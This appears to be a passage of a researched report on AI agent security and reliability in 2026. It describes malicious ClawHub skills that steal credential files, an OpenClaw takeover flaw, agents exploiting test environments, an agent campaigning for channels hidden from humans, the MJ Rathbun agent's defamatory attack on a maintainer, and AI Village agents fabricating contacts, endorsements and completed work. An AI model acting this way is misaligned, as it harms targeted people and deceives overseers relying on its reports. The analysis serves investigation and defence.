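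A user called Rufio, not Eudaemon_0, had found the malware. Rufio scanned all 286 skills on ClawdHub, OpenClaw's skill registry, with YARA, which searches files for patterns typical of malware. One skill posed as a weather tool but read the file where many agents keep their passwords and keys and sent the contents to an outside website. It is unclear whether Rufio is an agent or a person.

The Moltbook post named the file and the website, so others could test the claim. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit by a security company, lists a skill called "rankaj" that was also disguised as a weather tool, read the same file and sent it to the same website. Koi doesn't mention the post, but the two descriptions match so closely that they are almost certainly of the same skill.

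The warning was right, but the scan behind it greatly understated the problem. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot skills ganked your crypto*, attackers published 28 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January and another 386 by 2 February. Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on the registry, which had been renamed ClawHub, and counted 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. Sixteen of the antivirus programs that VirusTotal (2026) uses to check files flagged the Mac version of malware from these skills, and that file's digital fingerprint matches one on Koi's list.

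Rufio may have run the scan before most of these skills appeared. A search for suspicious code could also have missed them, because most of the campaign's skills contained no malware. Their instructions told the user to install a "prerequisite" from somewhere else, and that download was the malware. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found that 84.2% of 632 vulnerabilities in malicious skills were in the plain-language instruction file. A pattern scanner can fail to distinguish a request to install something from ordinary documentation.

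Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. Rufio's scan found 0.3% and Koi's audit 12%, while *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 registry entries, or 0.16%. That study covered a far larger collection and ran the skills in an isolated environment. Koi audited one registry during an attack, so its figure is a poor guide to skills in general.

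Koi's audit also began with an agent. Its report is written in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent that works for the researcher Oren Yomtov. Alex had been installing skills regularly and asked Yomtov who was vetting them. They audited the registry together, and Yomtov validated every finding. This is the best-supported case of an agent raising a security concern about its own surroundings, though Koi sells protection against such attacks and so has a reason to tell the story this way. Koi also offers agents a skill that checks other skills. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, including fake security scanners, so an agent looking for protection could easily have installed one of those instead.

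Eudaemon_0 proposed four remedies: signed skills, a record of who had vouched for each one, a list of the access each skill needs, and regular community scans. The access list is probably the most useful if the software enforces it, because a weather tool doesn't need to read a password file. A signature shows who published a skill but not whether it is safe. Eudaemon_0 also wanted Moltbook to verify skill authors' identities, which would have been a bad choice, since Moltbook was about to leak the keys its agents used to identify themselves.

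### Bob's three unnamed flaws

In a post on 21 April 2026, Renze wrote, "I found three critical vulnerabilities in common agent frameworks." Renze also said that no one had audited these frameworks. The post names no framework, describes no flaw and gives no CVE number, so readers can't check the claim or find out whether a fix exists.

The claim may also mean only that Bob's own software used packages with known flaws. It appears under the words "Dependencies with CVEs", and Renze adds that the crew now runs CVE scans on every dependency, meaning every outside package its software uses. Such a scan compares the packages with the public catalogue, so it finds flaws that somebody else has already reported. If Bob found these three that way, they would still be worth fixing, but the finding would contradict the statement that no one had audited the packages.

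Five days later, Renze published an advertisement for the crew's paid checking service, which includes a scan for known flaws in dependencies. This gives Bob a commercial reason to sound alarming, though the earlier claim may still be true. Bob could settle most of the doubt by publishing three CVE numbers, which would have no downside if the flaws are already in the catalogue.

### What outsiders found on the same systems

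CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in OpenClaw itself. If a user opened a malicious link, an attacker could take over the user's agent and run commands on the user's computer. *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable.

Two security companies found the flaw separately, and both used AI. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes how Ethiack set up its own copy of OpenClaw and told its AI tester, Hackian, to attack it. Hackian confirmed the flaw after about an hour and 40 minutes. At depthfirst, an automated audit flagged the dangerous pattern in OpenClaw's code, and a researcher combined it with another weakness to complete the attack, according to the company's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*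 (2026). The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), cites both reports.

People chose the target, but AI did much of the searching, so this was not a case of people finding what AI had missed. The agents running on OpenClaw had other work, such as selling guides or answering email. OpenClaw's code is public, so they could have read the same files if their operators had asked. The case provides little evidence about whether such agents can find serious flaws, but it suggests that they are unlikely to come across one during their normal work.

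*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), citing the security company Wiz, reports that Moltbook's exposed database leaked personal data and 1.5 million API tokens, the keys that agents use to post, within days of the site's opening. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* warns that the leaked keys let outsiders impersonate bots, which makes it even less certain who wrote the site's posts.

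Agents also gave secrets away in their posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched Moltbook's posts for text formatted like credentials and detected cloud keys, login tokens and passwords. Because they matched only the format, some of these may be expired or made up.

Security took up little of the agents' conversation. Of the 361,605 posts that Dube and colleagues collected, about 2,000, or less than 1%, were in the forum called "security". The true share is higher because agents also discussed security in other forums, including the general forum, where Eudaemon_0 posted its warning.

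Here is how far the evidence goes in each case:

| Report | Who found it | Furthest step reached | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springdrift's faults | The agent, Curragh | Fixed | Only the operator checked |
| The weather skill | Rufio; Eudaemon_0 spread the warning | Confirmed | Koi doesn't say that it is the same skill |
| ClawHub's 341 malicious skills | Koi's agent and a researcher | Confirmed, at least in part | VirusTotal's analysis covers only some of them |
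| Bob's three flaws | Bob | Claimed | No names or CVE numbers |
| OpenClaw's takeover flaw | Two companies, using AI | Fixed | None of importance |
| Moltbook's database | Wiz | Confirmed | Tenable may be relying on Wiz's report |

The registry can remove a malicious skill only after somebody notices it, and there is no real equivalent of a software fix. Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* reports that ClawHub's maintainer, when told of the attack, admitted that the registry could not be secured. ClawHub later added automatic scanning, but Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, still found five malicious skills between February and May that ClawHub had not blocked. ClawHub removed them after receiving a report.

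Removing a malicious skill from a site also leaves existing copies in place. In July 2026, a malicious skill on another site, skills.sh, passed 1.7 million installations, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The hosting sites took it down within twelve hours of hearing about it. But a skill is a folder of files that users copy to their own machines, and there is no way to recall those copies.

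### False alarms

Tekofsky reports that in July 2025, while the AI Village's agents were competing to run merchandise shops, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook its own misclicks for signs of a failing computer and spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* reproduces the agent's public plea for help, dated 9 July, which describes "a series of catastrophic system failures" and complete isolation.

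The editor's notes in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* show that Gemini was not isolated. It had emailed the Village's helpdesk before publishing the plea, and it ignored the reply. The notes also record one real fault in the software that connected Gemini to its terminal. A real fault makes a false alarm harder to dismiss, because the agent can cite it as proof that its other claims are true.

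Tekofsky reports that Gemini's complaints led other agents to doubt their own computers. The belief later returned in a stronger form. By June 2026, Gemini had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" that claimed "irrefutable proof" of an intelligent adversary working through the system, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. The staff then asked the other agents to help Gemini, which ran some basic network tests that it could have run weeks earlier. The results contradicted the theory, and Gemini withdrew its claim the same afternoon, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026).

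DeepSeek mistook bad indentation for a hidden message. The Village's agents were building a game together, and each day some of them secretly became saboteurs who had to slip a reference to an egg into the code. DeepSeek converted the irregular spacing in GPT-5's code into the letters E and G and got EGGEEEGEEGGEEG. It treated this as a possible secret signature, although the spacing had no pattern and the code contained no reference to an egg. The Village voted GPT-5 out, according to Kozobarich.

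DeepSeek's method was very likely to produce an "EGG" whatever the spacing was. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible strings of 14 letters in which each letter is E or G, and only 1,596 of them do not contain "EGG". If the letters are random, there is about a 90% chance that the word appears at least once. DeepSeek could have discovered this by applying the same method to code from an agent that nobody suspected.

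In the same game, the group also dismissed a correct accusation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, and Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet denied it, even after another agent produced the timestamped logs. Some agents couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information". The group had already accepted an invented code, and both mistakes show that its agreement was a poor substitute for checking the record.

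Eudaemon_0 also campaigned against agents that it thought were upvoting posts automatically. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* reports that the posts seemed to have only one or two upvotes each, and suggests that Eudaemon_0 may have been unable to read the counts. Moltbook's voting turned out to have flaws, though not clearly the one Eudaemon_0 described. Each warning therefore needs its own check, because an agent's accuracy on one is weak evidence about the next.

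### Handling a flaw after finding it

Handling a security flaw responsibly means getting it repaired without causing harm. Security researchers normally test only systems they have permission to attack. They tell the maintainers privately about any flaw they find, in enough detail to reproduce it, and publish after a repair is available. With malware such as the weather skill, an immediate public warning makes more sense, because the attackers already know about it and the users don't.

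Ethiack mostly followed the usual procedure. Hackian attacked the company's own copy of OpenClaw, and a separate program checked the result. Ethiack reported the flaw about three hours after Hackian confirmed it, and Ethiack then supplied a fix. OpenClaw's maintainers added the fix to the main code about two days after the report. Branquinho's article, which links to working attack code, is dated 29 January. The repaired version came out on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). If both dates are right and the link was in the article from the start, attackers had access to the code a day before most users could install a repaired version.

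Because agents need permission to test a system, it is also less clear that those on Moltbook should have found its exposed database. An agent that searched a site it had joined for weaknesses would have been acting like an intruder, even if it meant well. Operators who want their agents to look for flaws should specify which systems the agents may test and whom to tell about what they find.

An agent can also detect a problem and get no response, because nothing forces anyone to act on the warning. On 21 March, Bob's health check found that the program handling its conversations had stopped. Renze says the check recorded the same warning 180 times in six hours without alerting a person. (At the five-minute interval Renze gives elsewhere, six hours would allow only 72 checks.) Ruth, the agent that reviews the crew's work, reportedly flagged one database vulnerability three times in a week,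 because the agents that released the code believed they had already checked it.

The greatest worry is that an agent will exploit a flaw it finds. Curragh told Brady that it did not want to be able to edit its own records or change its safety limits, because this would make it "less trustworthy, not more capable". That is the right answer, but Curragh had nothing to gain from the faults it reported. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had exploited flaws in their test environment instead of reporting them.

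## How much a person was steering

Suppose an agent's account on Moltbook publishes a post arguing that agents need private channels. Any of these events could have produced it:

- A person wrote the post and submitted it with the agent's key.
- The operator told the agent to write about private channels.
- The agent's instruction file describes it as a champion of privacy, and a timer woke it.
- Moltbook's own instructions suggested the topic.
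- The agent read other posts and picked the topic itself.

The post looks the same in all five cases. Its style may show that a language model wrote it, but not who asked for it. AgentFolio's identity test doesn't help either, since it mostly checks whether an agent calls itself an AI. An outsider needs other evidence: logs of the agent's sessions, its instruction files, the timing of its posts, or the operator's testimony. For most public agents, only the timing is freely available.

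### People behind Moltbook's accounts

Anyone who had the keys from Moltbook's exposed database could post as an agent. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz, the security company that found the leak, could also edit existing posts. Nagli said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. He helped Moltbook fix the flaws, but the fixes could not establish who had written the earlier posts.

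Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in the database when the site's claimed total was more than 1.6 million agents, or about 94 per owner. But Nagli had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If the total includes those, the average for everyone else is closer to 35.

One person could also flood the site through a few accounts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected by 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts, which is plausible, although the comments were more varied than one would expect from a single script.

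Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found that several viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed on Moltbook, according to Li. An account posing as Grok passed the site's ownership check, which relies on a post from the owner's X account. A person later admitted to arranging this with "an exploit" in Grok, Astral Codex Ten reports. Researchers often have to leave authorship open. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), for example, acknowledges that it did not check whether every account it studied was non-human.

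It is harder to tell how much a person was steering Eudaemon_0, the agent that spread the warning about malicious skills. It alarmed some observers by campaigning for encrypted messaging between agents, safe from "humans watching the feed". But its human user had made the messaging app it preferred. Astral Codex Ten attributes the campaign more to excessive loyalty than to rebellion, perhaps with some direct human control.

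Software posted most of Eudaemon_0's output, rather than a person typing it. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, counted 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Of the gaps between comments, 48% were under five seconds, and two comments of more than 700 characters each arrived less than a millisecond apart. The campaign still served the operator's interests, and a person can heavily steer an account even when its posting is fully automated.

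A person can steer an agent long before it posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes operators writing files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to "a programmable persona". This comparison fits some agents better than others, because operators differ in how much they leave for the agent to decide.

Moltbook also steered its agents. In its skill file, it suggested that they share something they had helped their human with, and Li found that 17.2% of posts before the site's shutdown contained "my human" language. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the number of daily posts halved when Moltbook redesigned its heartbeat checklist in March. This required no action from the agents' operators.

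### What posting times can show

Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones by their timing. An agent on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments should break the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

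An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps between posts of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours scores about 1.4. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous, scores above 1 as human-influenced, and scores in between as unclear.

The version of 12 February covers 226,938 posts from 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 of those agents had posted the five times that the method required. Li had released an earlier version five days before, with quite different results:

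| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts needed to classify an account | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the change to the longer period and to leaving out comments. Some accounts that had looked regular over a few days looked irregular over two weeks. The results depend so much on the length of the period that they are a poor basis for estimating how many agents people were steering.

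The study also had no accounts whose true status was known, so it could not measure how often the method was right. In the first version, accounts with irregular timing were more likely to post promotional material and to have owners with no followers on X. In the second, neither content nor ownership was significantly associated with timing.

That left a shutdown as the main test. Li says Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach and reset every agent's login token. Li reports that human-influenced accounts returned first, based on the irregular timing of 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours. Elsewhere in the paper, Li explains a high autonomous share on 3 to 6 February by claiming that timer-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. These claims contradict each other, but Li presents both as support for the method.

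The shutdown may also have distorted the scores. An agent that posts every four hours would have a CoV of about 1.4 if its record contained 20 normal gaps and one 44-hour gap from the shutdown. The method would then label it human-influenced, even though its schedule was perfectly regular. The methods section of the first version mentions no correction for this.

Irregular timing is common even among plainly automated accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their study. One had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The comparison with Li's result is imperfect because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, but their finding shows that bursts and pauses don't require a person.

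Lewis lists some ordinary causes of irregular timing. An agent may respond to a mention, hit a limit on requests, decide not to post, or stop because its owner's laptop has shut down. Even a person who causes the irregularity may not have influenced what the agent posted. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on a 20-minute timer and restarted failed sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. An outsider looking only at the timestamps could have mistaken these restarts for prompts to post.

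Regular timing is better evidence that an account is automated, but it doesn't show that the agent chose its own topics. An operator can put a topic in a file that the agent reads at every heartbeat, and the resulting posts will be as regular as any others.

Li reports that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous account. The study looked for the first appearance of six themes, including claims of consciousness, anti-human manifestos and Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans. Only four of the accounts that started them had a timing class. Just 15.3% of classified accounts counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous account about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). According to Astral Codex Ten, the person whose agent founded Crustafarianism said it happened "while I slept". Astral Codex Ten suspects that people helped keep the religion going, but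 Li's data can't show whether they did. The 54.8% is best read as the share of classified accounts with irregular timing. The stronger reasons to doubt Moltbook's viral posts are the open database and Stewart's tracing of the screenshots.

### MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh

The MJ Rathbun case has more kinds of evidence than most. In February 2026, the agent submitted a change to Matplotlib that would make part of the library faster. Shambaugh closed it as routine, because Matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to be involved in every new contribution and had set this task aside for beginners. He explained on The Shamblog that he had spent longer describing the improvement than he would have needed to write it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worth including.

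MJ Rathbun responded with an article of about 1,100 words on its blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked for personal information about him. Its article accused him of prejudice and claimed he had acted out of insecurity to "protect his little fiefdom". According to The Shamblog, it also presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed lessons it had learned, including "Fight back". It later published an apology but left the attack online.

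GitHub's public records gave the first clues about who was in control. According to The Shamblog, the agent worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the article eight hours in. Hardly anyone could keep that up by hand, so software was almost certainly running the account, but its operator could have sent it an instruction at any point. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day and concluded that the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake, since the agent was often replying to other people. The pattern could easily be mistaken for the operator's own schedule.

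The anonymous operator later called the agent a "social experiment" and said they had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders and blog frequently about its work. By the operator's account, most of their later messages were short, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator said they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

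The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. The statement on The Shamblog includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but they appear among denials, so the operator probably left out "not". The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the criticism that followed. The operator also apologized conditionally, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize", according to The Decoder, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

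Even an honest operator may underestimate how much help an agent gets. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents run by the researchers themselves, found that most apparently autonomous actions still involved a person, who might notice a failure, restart a job or tell the agent to check its email. MJ Rathbun's operator quoted several messages of this kind but published no full record of them.

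The operator also shared the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. It included the lines "Your a scientific programming God!", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but also "Don't be an asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. It is unclear from the file who wrote each line, because OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to edit it. Misspellings suggest that a person wrote some of the lines, while others read more like a model's work. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. Shambaugh had earlier asked for the file's full history, which could have answered the question.

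Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the article without instructions or approval, either because the operator had given it a combative personality or because it had edited itself to be combative. He gave a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted a chatbot to write it.

Much of Shambaugh's evidence for the first explanation fits the second equally well. The agent researched and wrote its posts too quickly for a person, in a style unlike the operator's, but a ten-word message from the operator could have produced the same article. The better evidence is that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling, and that nobody had much reason to expect the article to spread. However, the operator was anonymous, had a reason to play down any involvement, and published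 no logs. The first explanation still seems the most likely, but Shambaugh's 75% estimate is a personal judgement and depends partly on testimony that nobody can check.

Part of his support for the 5% is a misreading of Li's study. He says it estimates that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, but the 54% is for accounts with irregular timing, which could include many that nobody was prompting.

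### Does it matter who chose the attack?

Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the article matters less than people think, calling it "a distinction with little difference". If the operator did order it, one person with a hundred agents could cheaply harass thousands of people without being traced. If nobody ordered it, software attacked a person who stood in its way.

He is largely right about the effect on the person under attack. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. Those readers were responding to the article's rhetoric, which would have been just as persuasive if the operator had told the agent to write it.

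The difference matters much more for preventing the next attack. If operators order such articles, the number of attacks depends on how many people want to harass someone. If agents write them unprompted, it depends on how many agents are running with similar files, and a well-meaning operator could be responsible for an attack. Requiring the operator's approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person would help in the second case, but it would not stop an operator who wanted the article.

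Blame also depends on how much a person was steering. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog objected that failing to separate what a person directed from what an agent did on its own lets people pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent software error. The objection is serious because an operator can easily blame the agent when nobody else can see its instructions. An operator who tells an agent to respond however it likes and lets it publish without review is still responsible for carelessness, but that is different from ordering an attack.

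### Records that would settle the question

The AI Village's public logs allow a much better answer. If one of its agents published an attack, a reader could look up the goal the staff had set, any messages the staff had sent that week, and the agent's steps before it published. The reader could also count how often people intervened. The staff's usual two to five messages per goal amount to one every four to ten hours of running time for a goal that lasted one 20-hour week.

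This count leaves out approvals and automatic nudges, and it treats all messages as equal, even though a message that sets a goal can determine everything the agents do for a week. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) offers a more useful way to report interventions. In one example, an operator told an agent to develop a research question, then reminded it to check results, told it when to post and helped it install software. The paper classes this later help as mainly administrative, and reports that the agent chose its own hypothesis and methods. Readers can then see that the agent needed a person's help to finish the job, but not to direct the science.

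To check a claim of autonomy, an outsider would need these records:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Every message from a person to the agent, with its time | Whether someone ordered or approved an action |
| The instruction and memory files, with every edit and its author | Who wrote the lines that shaped the action |
| What started each session: a timer, a mention or a person | Whether irregular timing came from the operator |
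| The prompts, model outputs and tool calls before the action | Where the idea first appeared |
| Every restart, repair and approval | How much help the agent needed |
| A list of everyone able to post from the account | Whether a person could have bypassed the agent |

The operator usually controls these records and could delete an awkward message. One safeguard is to publish a digital fingerprint of the log each day, a short code that would no longer match the log if anyone changed it later. This would not reveal an instruction that the operator never logged. A model provider could keep its own copy of what passed through its service, but MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

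Ownership is easier to prove. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to run MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account, but not that their story was true. The messages and session logs from the eight hours before the article would probably be enough to tell whether anyone had ordered it. Finding out who wrote "Don't stand down" would require the file's full history.

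## What agents say they did, and what they did

People and other agents mostly learn what an agent has done from its own reports, such as "email sent" or "tests passed", and base further work on them. Some of these reports are false, often with no sign that the agent meant to deceive anyone. The best-documented cases come from the AI Village.

### A contact list that never existed

In spring 2025, while the Village's agents were organising their event in a San Francisco park, o3 convinced the others that it had a contact list of 93 people, which did not exist. Tekofsky estimates that each agent lost more than eight hours as a result. The four agents worked two hours a day, so this amounts to more than four working days, or over 32 hours of agent time in total.

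Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, describes o3's habit of inventing placeholder details, which may explain the list. When the staff gave o3 an empty memory file and asked it to open a Twitter account, it got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password. Asked to create a personal website, it invented a person called Alex Doe. Such a placeholder is harmless until the agent shortens its memory and leaves out that the placeholder was made up. Tekofsky did not find this habit in any of the other agents.

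Agents sometimes keep a false belief after people correct it. Kozobarich describes an incident in which the agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents took this as gaslighting. They treated their search as evidence that the document was real, though their logs showed only that they had searched for it. A Claude Opus 4.5 agent later wrote a history of the Village that describes the agents as choosing "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

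### From a polite rejection to 100 million beneficiaries

Later in 2025, the staff asked the agents to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a person may qualify for, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered, sending separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kozobarich thinks Heifer's response was probably automated, in which case perhaps nobody there looked at the tool.

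Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the polite reply "shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and it called this "social proof". The agents then recorded the supposed validation in memory as something to include in all future outreach. In the emails that followed, the claim kept growing:

| Agent | What it claimed about Heifer |
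|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A Senior Director had tested the tool, and Heifer found it "valuable" |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the tool |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Heifer had pointed out its potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated the tool and was "deploying globally" |

According to Kozobarich, by the end of the campaign agents were claiming that Heifer used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut its screening time by 90%.

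Haiku 4.5 may have believed what Sonnet 4.5 told it. Opus 4.1 is harder to excuse, because it had received a rejection itself and understood it. Tekofsky found both the rejection and Sonnet's "social proof" in Opus 4.1's memory file, which the scaffold includes in every prompt. Tekofsky calls this "doublethink", meaning the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The same agents also invented claims when they had nothing to misread, so a misread email can't be the whole explanation. In a second campaign, they promoted a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcasters. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up, Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had adopted it, and 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials and usage figures. Most of the agents wrote accurate emails at first and started inventing claims after five to ten emails.

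In two weeks, the four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, and most contained false claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. GPT-5 sent seven emails, some with invented endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, but judging by the Claude agents' emails, seven may be too few to show whether an agent will stay accurate. The staff have since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

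### Why a search for intent misses most falsehoods

In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that the staff had not noticed any case in which an agent stated in its reasoning that it would lie and then lied. The staff then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did. These agents reported fake web addresses or actions they had never taken. The staff had evidently missed these cases in their earlier, more casual reading.

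The rate of 64 in 109,000, or about one in 1,700, counts only cases where an agent's reasoning mentioned a plan to fabricate, and agents can make false claims without any such plan. The outreach campaigns alone produced more than 150 emails with false claims, over twice the number of cases in the review, and Tekofsky found no declared intention to lie behind them.

In their reasoning, agents often name the kind of sentence they want to write without considering whether it is true. Before 3.7 Sonnet made up its usage figures, it had written only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", a note that someone planning to look up the figures might also have written.

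An agent can invent placeholder data and report it as real days later. When it invents the data, it knows the data is fake but doesn't plan to mislead anyone. By the time it writes the report, it may have forgotten. In that case, no single piece of reasoning contains both the knowledge and the false statement, so a reviewer looking for a lie would find nothing. A reviewer would also find no lie when an agent sincerely repeats another agent's mistake. The staff also read summaries, which may leave out an intention that appeared in the full reasoning.

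Many false reports exaggerate how much work the agent has done. During one Village goal, 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had successfully programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had no robot and had run no tests. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them, according to Tekofsky.

Agents outside the Village also misreport what they did. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents harmless instructions and never encouraged them to lie. When an agent could not complete a task, it often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source of information without mentioning it. This behaviour appeared in every agent tested. Several models created a file and passed it off as one they had downloaded. *Agents of Chaos* also found several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete when the state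 of the computer showed otherwise.

A better method is to check the claim against the trace that the action should have left. A sent email appears in the sender's outbox, and a download leaves a record of a connection. One of the Village's followers checked 3.7 Sonnet's report that it had sent outreach emails and set up an Instagram page for its shop, then emailed the agent to point out that it had done neither. This method can't reveal why an agent said something false, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the work mostly needs to know whether it was done.

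### Silent failures

An accurate log can also mislead. On 21 March 2026, for example, Bob Renze's health check logged for six hours that Bob's conversation program was down, but alerted nobody. The check counted the running copies of the program and, if there were none, wrote a warning to a file. The scheduler showed no failures because the check had run properly each time. Renze reports 47 delayed replies and three conversations in which Bob seemed not to respond. One user restarted their own software, thinking the fault was theirs.

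Bob changed the code to alert a person instead of writing to the file. It then deliberately stopped the program to test the alert. The alert didn't arrive the first time because the new code also had a bug. Without that test, Bob would again have wrongly reported that something worked.

Bob's scheduled jobs failed in a similar way. Renze describes an agent that tried to save a file in a folder it could no longer write to, did not notice the error, and reported success. Bob now requires each job to log something others can check, such as the ID of a changed record. In the first week, this requirement revealed two jobs that had produced nothing for a month while the system listed them as complete. In another case, an agent returned "success" for three days while it updated the wrong database record.

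The advice is sound, but Renze's accounts of these failures are unreliable. At the start of the post about scheduled jobs, Renze writes that Bob learned of a missing blog article when somebody asked about it 14 hours later, but by the end writes that a separate check raised the alarm. On 30 March, Renze wrote about a health check that had failed silently for six hours "last week" and blamed changed credentials. This may have been a second failure, or the one from 21 March attributed to a different cause.

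### 454 tasks or 16,400?

In April 2026, Renze published these figures within five days:

| Date | Claim | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April | 454 tasks in "about six months" | About 2.5 tasks a day |
| 24 April | Live for 100 days, averaging 164 tasks a day | About 16,400 tasks |
| 24 April | 298 tasks in "the last 5.3 hours" | About 56 tasks an hour |
| 26 April | 298 tasks in 5.3 hours, described as "yesterday's actual number" | The same burst, apparently on a later date |

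The second total is 36 times the first. The two posts appeared 54 hours apart, and the crew of agents that Bob works with can't have made up the difference in that time. Even at 56 tasks an hour without a break, it would have added only about 3,000. Neither period fits Bob's February start date.

At 164 tasks a day, the crew would finish 454 tasks in less than three days, but there may be an innocent explanation for the discrepancy. The 454 tasks may be substantial ones, such as an article or a code review, while the 164 a day may include small routine jobs. The daily figure may also cover all 11 agents in the crew, and the 454 only some of them. Or 164 may be a recent average that Renze wrongly applied to the whole 100 days.

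The number of completed tasks depends heavily on what counts as a task. A health check that runs every five minutes would alone add 288 completions a day, so even the figure of 164 must leave out some routine jobs. Renze also complains about agents whose 50 or more completed tasks were really "50 variations of 'I thought about this'".

It is also possible that the model writing the posts made up some of the numbers. An outsider can't tell, because Renze doesn't define a task or publish the records. Renze says the figure of 298 tasks came from a query to Paperclip, the crew's task manager, but doesn't show the query or its result. A list of completed tasks with their dates and types would probably settle the question in a few minutes.

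The figure of 298 tasks also breaks one of Bob's own rules. Renze says in the post of 26 April that evidence must be less than 24 hours old when somebody checks it, but the same figure had appeared about 64 hours earlier as the total for "the last 5.3 hours". Renze is far more likely to have reused the number than the crew is to have completed exactly 298 tasks in exactly 5.3 hours twice. If Renze drafted the later post soon after the burst, "yesterday" would have been correct at the time.

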